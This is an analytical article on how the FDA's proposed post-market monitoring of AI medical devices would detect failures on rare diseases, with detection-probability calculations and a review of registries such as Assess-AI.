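If neither evaluation before release nor clinicians catch that a model misses a rare disease, later diagnostic tests can still reveal the failure, but only if somebody collects the diagnoses and compares them with the model's earlier output. The monitoring methods that the FDA is considering mostly target other problems, and even a large hospital network could need years to detect a serious weakness on one rare disease.

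### The FDA's proposed exchange

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains the reasoning. Tests before release can't fully capture a device whose outputs vary and which may change later, for example when another company updates the model it is built on. The paper outlines three monitoring tools:

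- Manufacturers could rerun benchmarks periodically and compare the results with thresholds set in advance.
- Clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs.
- Manufacturers could monitor for drift, meaning a loss of performance when the patients, the data or the underlying model change.

Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports requiring less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a device on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. It also says that companies must pay for the study before they have any revenue, which can bankrupt them. Its clients would save money under the exchange. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade news site MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring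 because current standards are too loose. Her reason supports more monitoring, but it doesn't support reducing testing before release.

Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this exchange before. Its guidance on higher-risk and novel devices allows data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, and Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole will almost certainly require new legislation. Harrison.ai's petition proposed a similar exchange for conventional radiology software, and the FDA refused it. The agency is trying something similar in TEMPO, a digital health pilot that, according to MedTech Dive, exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they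 collect real-world data. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### What each tool would find

Rerunning a benchmark can show that an update has made a model worse at something the benchmark covers, but it can't reveal a failure on a disease the benchmark lacks. The test set for Pillar-0, for instance, had no positive case of hepatic adenoma, so it can't measure how well the model detects that tumour, however many times it is rerun.

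Clinicians who review real cases could come across any disease, but a random sample will rarely include a very rare one. If they review 1,000 scans a month, they have an 11% chance over a year of seeing at least one scan with a disease that appears in 1 of every 100,000 scans. If the model misses 40% of such cases, the chance that the year's sample includes a miss is under 5%, and the reviewer still has to recognise it.

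The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics. An agent could check every scan, but it might miss the same rare conditions as the model it monitors. It would probably be more useful for searching later pathology reports for confirmed diagnoses.

Drift alarms react to changes that affect many patients. Vara's monitoring system, for example, tracks cancer detection and recall rates. Suppose a model reads 3 million scans a year and flags 10% of them. Chance typically moves the yearly number of flags by about 520. If an update makes the model stop flagging the 30 patients a year who have a rare disease, the total falls by only 30. If the model has missed the disease since its release, the total doesn't change. Drift alarms are better suited to a new disease that spreads quickly, as COVID-19 did, because it alters many scans at once.

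### How long detection would take

A hospital network with 3 million scans a year would have about 30 patients a year with a disease that appears in 1 of 100,000 scans. If it learns the final diagnosis for a fifth of them, it has six cases to check. If the true sensitivity is 60% rather than the 90% the developers assumed, the network should expect about 2.4 misses among the six cases, compared with 0.6 at 90%.

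Chance can easily hide that difference. With a true sensitivity of 60%, there is a 23% chance that the six cases include no more than one miss. The table shows how the chance of detecting the difference rises with more cases. It assumes that the network raises an alarm only when a sensitivity of 90% would produce that many misses less than 5% of the time.

| Confirmed cases | Time at six a year | Misses needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 90% sensitivity | Chance of an alarm at 60% sensitivity |
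|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 year | 3 | 1.6% | 46% |
| 12 | 2 years | 4 | 2.6% | 77% |
| 18 | 3 years | 5 | 2.8% | 91% |
| 30 | 5 years | 7 | 2.6% | 98% |

After three years the network would probably have detected the problem, but by then the software would have missed about 36 patients, 27 more than if the developers' assumption had been correct. The network would also have needed to choose this disease to track. If it tracked 1,000 equally rare diseases and the software had a sensitivity of 90% on all of them, about 16 would trigger false alarms in the first year.

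The table also doesn't account for how the six known cases were found. They probably aren't typical of the 30, because patients whose scans the software flags are more likely to get further tests. At 60% sensitivity, the software flags 18 of the 30 patients and misses 12. If the network learns the diagnosis for 30% of the flagged patients but only 5% of the missed ones, it will know of 5.4 detected cases and 0.6 misses on average. The total is still six, but the sensitivity appears to be 90%, the figure the developers assumed. Collecting the same data for more years would make this wrong figure look more certain.

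### Finding every confirmed case

Five networks of this size would together have 30 confirmed cases a year, enough for a 98% chance of detecting the problem in the first year. They would need to use the same version of the software and record diagnoses in the same way. One network could also get 30 cases a year by learning the diagnosis of every patient with the disease. This would be better evidence than pooling cases from five networks, because it removes the bias towards flagged patients.

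Disease registries could supply many of the missing diagnoses. A cancer registry aims to record every cancer diagnosed in a region, whichever hospital found it. The network could match each new registration with any scans of that patient the software had read in, say, the previous two years. If the software cleared a scan and another hospital found a tumour a year later, the match would flag the scan as a possible miss.

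Registries for other rare diseases vary more. Many rely on specialist clinics to enrol patients, so they can leave out people who never reached a specialist. No registry includes undiagnosed patients, so if a disease takes five years to diagnose, a miss will be detected about five years late.

A radiologist then has to review each scan, because the disease may not have been visible yet. Someone who knows the diagnosis may see signs that a careful reader could reasonably have missed, so reviewers should read these scans without knowing the outcome, mixed with scans of people who stayed healthy. Reading 30 scans and some comparison scans might take a few days. With random sampling, a radiologist would have to read all 3 million scans to be sure of finding the same patients.

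### What exists now

On September 30, 2025, almost a year before its paper on generative AI, the FDA asked for evidence on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Manufacturers mostly test these devices on past cases or fixed benchmarks. The FDA noted that such tests give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

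According to MedTech Dive, more than 100 comments were submitted, and commenters disagreed about who should do the monitoring. The trade group AdvaMed opposed new requirements, arguing that existing quality rules already cover monitoring. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own, might not need monitoring after release. This makes some sense for drift, but a locked model that misses a disease at release will keep missing it.

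Hospitals wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring. The American Hospital Association said that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may not have the staff to monitor AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups took the same position on generative devices a year later, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Both sides have an interest in avoiding the cost. Neither can monitor conditions missing from the reference data alone, because the manufacturer understands the model but the hospital has the biopsy results. Manufacturers also have little commercial reason to search for misses that nobody has reported.

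Existing incident reports are unlikely to reveal failures on rare conditions. The American Hospital Association complained that the FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A doctor who diagnoses a rare disease may also not know that software cleared an earlier scan of the patient, so the missed diagnosis may go unreported.

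The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which it calls the first large-scale registry for monitoring AI performance. Software at each hospital compares the AI's output with the radiologist's final report and tracks the AI's version. Hospitals can compare their results with national figures. The registry collects information about each scan, such as the equipment and patient group, but not the images. In December 2025 the College reported that 2,321 facilities were using the platform that hosts Assess-AI. That platform also supports other programmes, so the figure doesn't show how many send data to the registry.

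This design works well for finding sites where the AI and the radiologists often disagree, but it is weak on diseases that both miss. Suppose radiologists confirm all 18 patients whom the AI flagged in the example above, but find only six of the 12 it missed. The comparison would show 18 detected cases out of 24, a sensitivity of 75% instead of 60%. The other six patients would count as agreement that nothing was wrong. The College recommends that experts review cases where the AI and the report disagree, so they would not review these six. The College also plans to connect the registry to hospitals' health records, which could reveal some of these missed cases if the records include the later diagnosis.

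In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the American College of Radiology (2026) proposed that manufacturers supply exempt devices only to sites that had agreed by contract to take part in a national registry. The College also wants the FDA to count participation in registries such as Assess-AI towards manufacturers' monitoring duties. It operates such a registry and would benefit from both proposals, but an independent registry would also make it harder for a manufacturer to overlook its own product's failures.

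The College's description of Assess-AI gives no results for individual conditions, so it is unclear whether the registry has exposed a failure on a rare one. Other evidence is also limited. The year-long silent test of Annalise CXR at five NHS sites resembled monitoring, but its 63,083 X-rays would have included, on average, only 0.6 patients with a disease present in 1 in 100,000. The FDA's 2022 warning about stroke software followed reports from real use, but it concerned a common emergency and doctors' misunderstanding of the product. Researchers found the hip-fracture model's errors on diseased bone by reviewing a test set, not by monitoring patients.

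### Turning confirmed cases into reference data

When a hospital finds an earlier scan of a patient who has a disease missing from the original test set, it gains a new test case. To make the case usable, it needs to save the scan, the software's output and the evidence for the diagnosis, such as a biopsy or genetic test. It should save cases the software detected as well as those it missed, because misses alone would make the software look worse than it is.

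These scans date from before the diagnosis, when the software could still have helped, unlike scans from specialist clinics. At 30 cases a year, a network would reach the 60-case minimum in two years. The manufacturer could then apply to add the disease to the device's list of tested conditions.

That plan fails if developers train the model on the same cases. Some manufacturers already have agreements with hospitals to train later versions on scans and final reports, according to the American College of Radiology. If half the cases went to training, collecting 60 for testing would take four years instead of two.

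Saved cases also make repeated benchmarking more useful. An update may change how well the software detects a rare disease, and waiting for enough new patients to measure the change could again take years. With 60 saved scans, a tester could check the new version before any hospital used it.

For the rarest diseases, even a national collection may never reach 60 cases. One confirmed miss still shows that the software can fail on the disease, and hospitals can then search their archives for similar patients.
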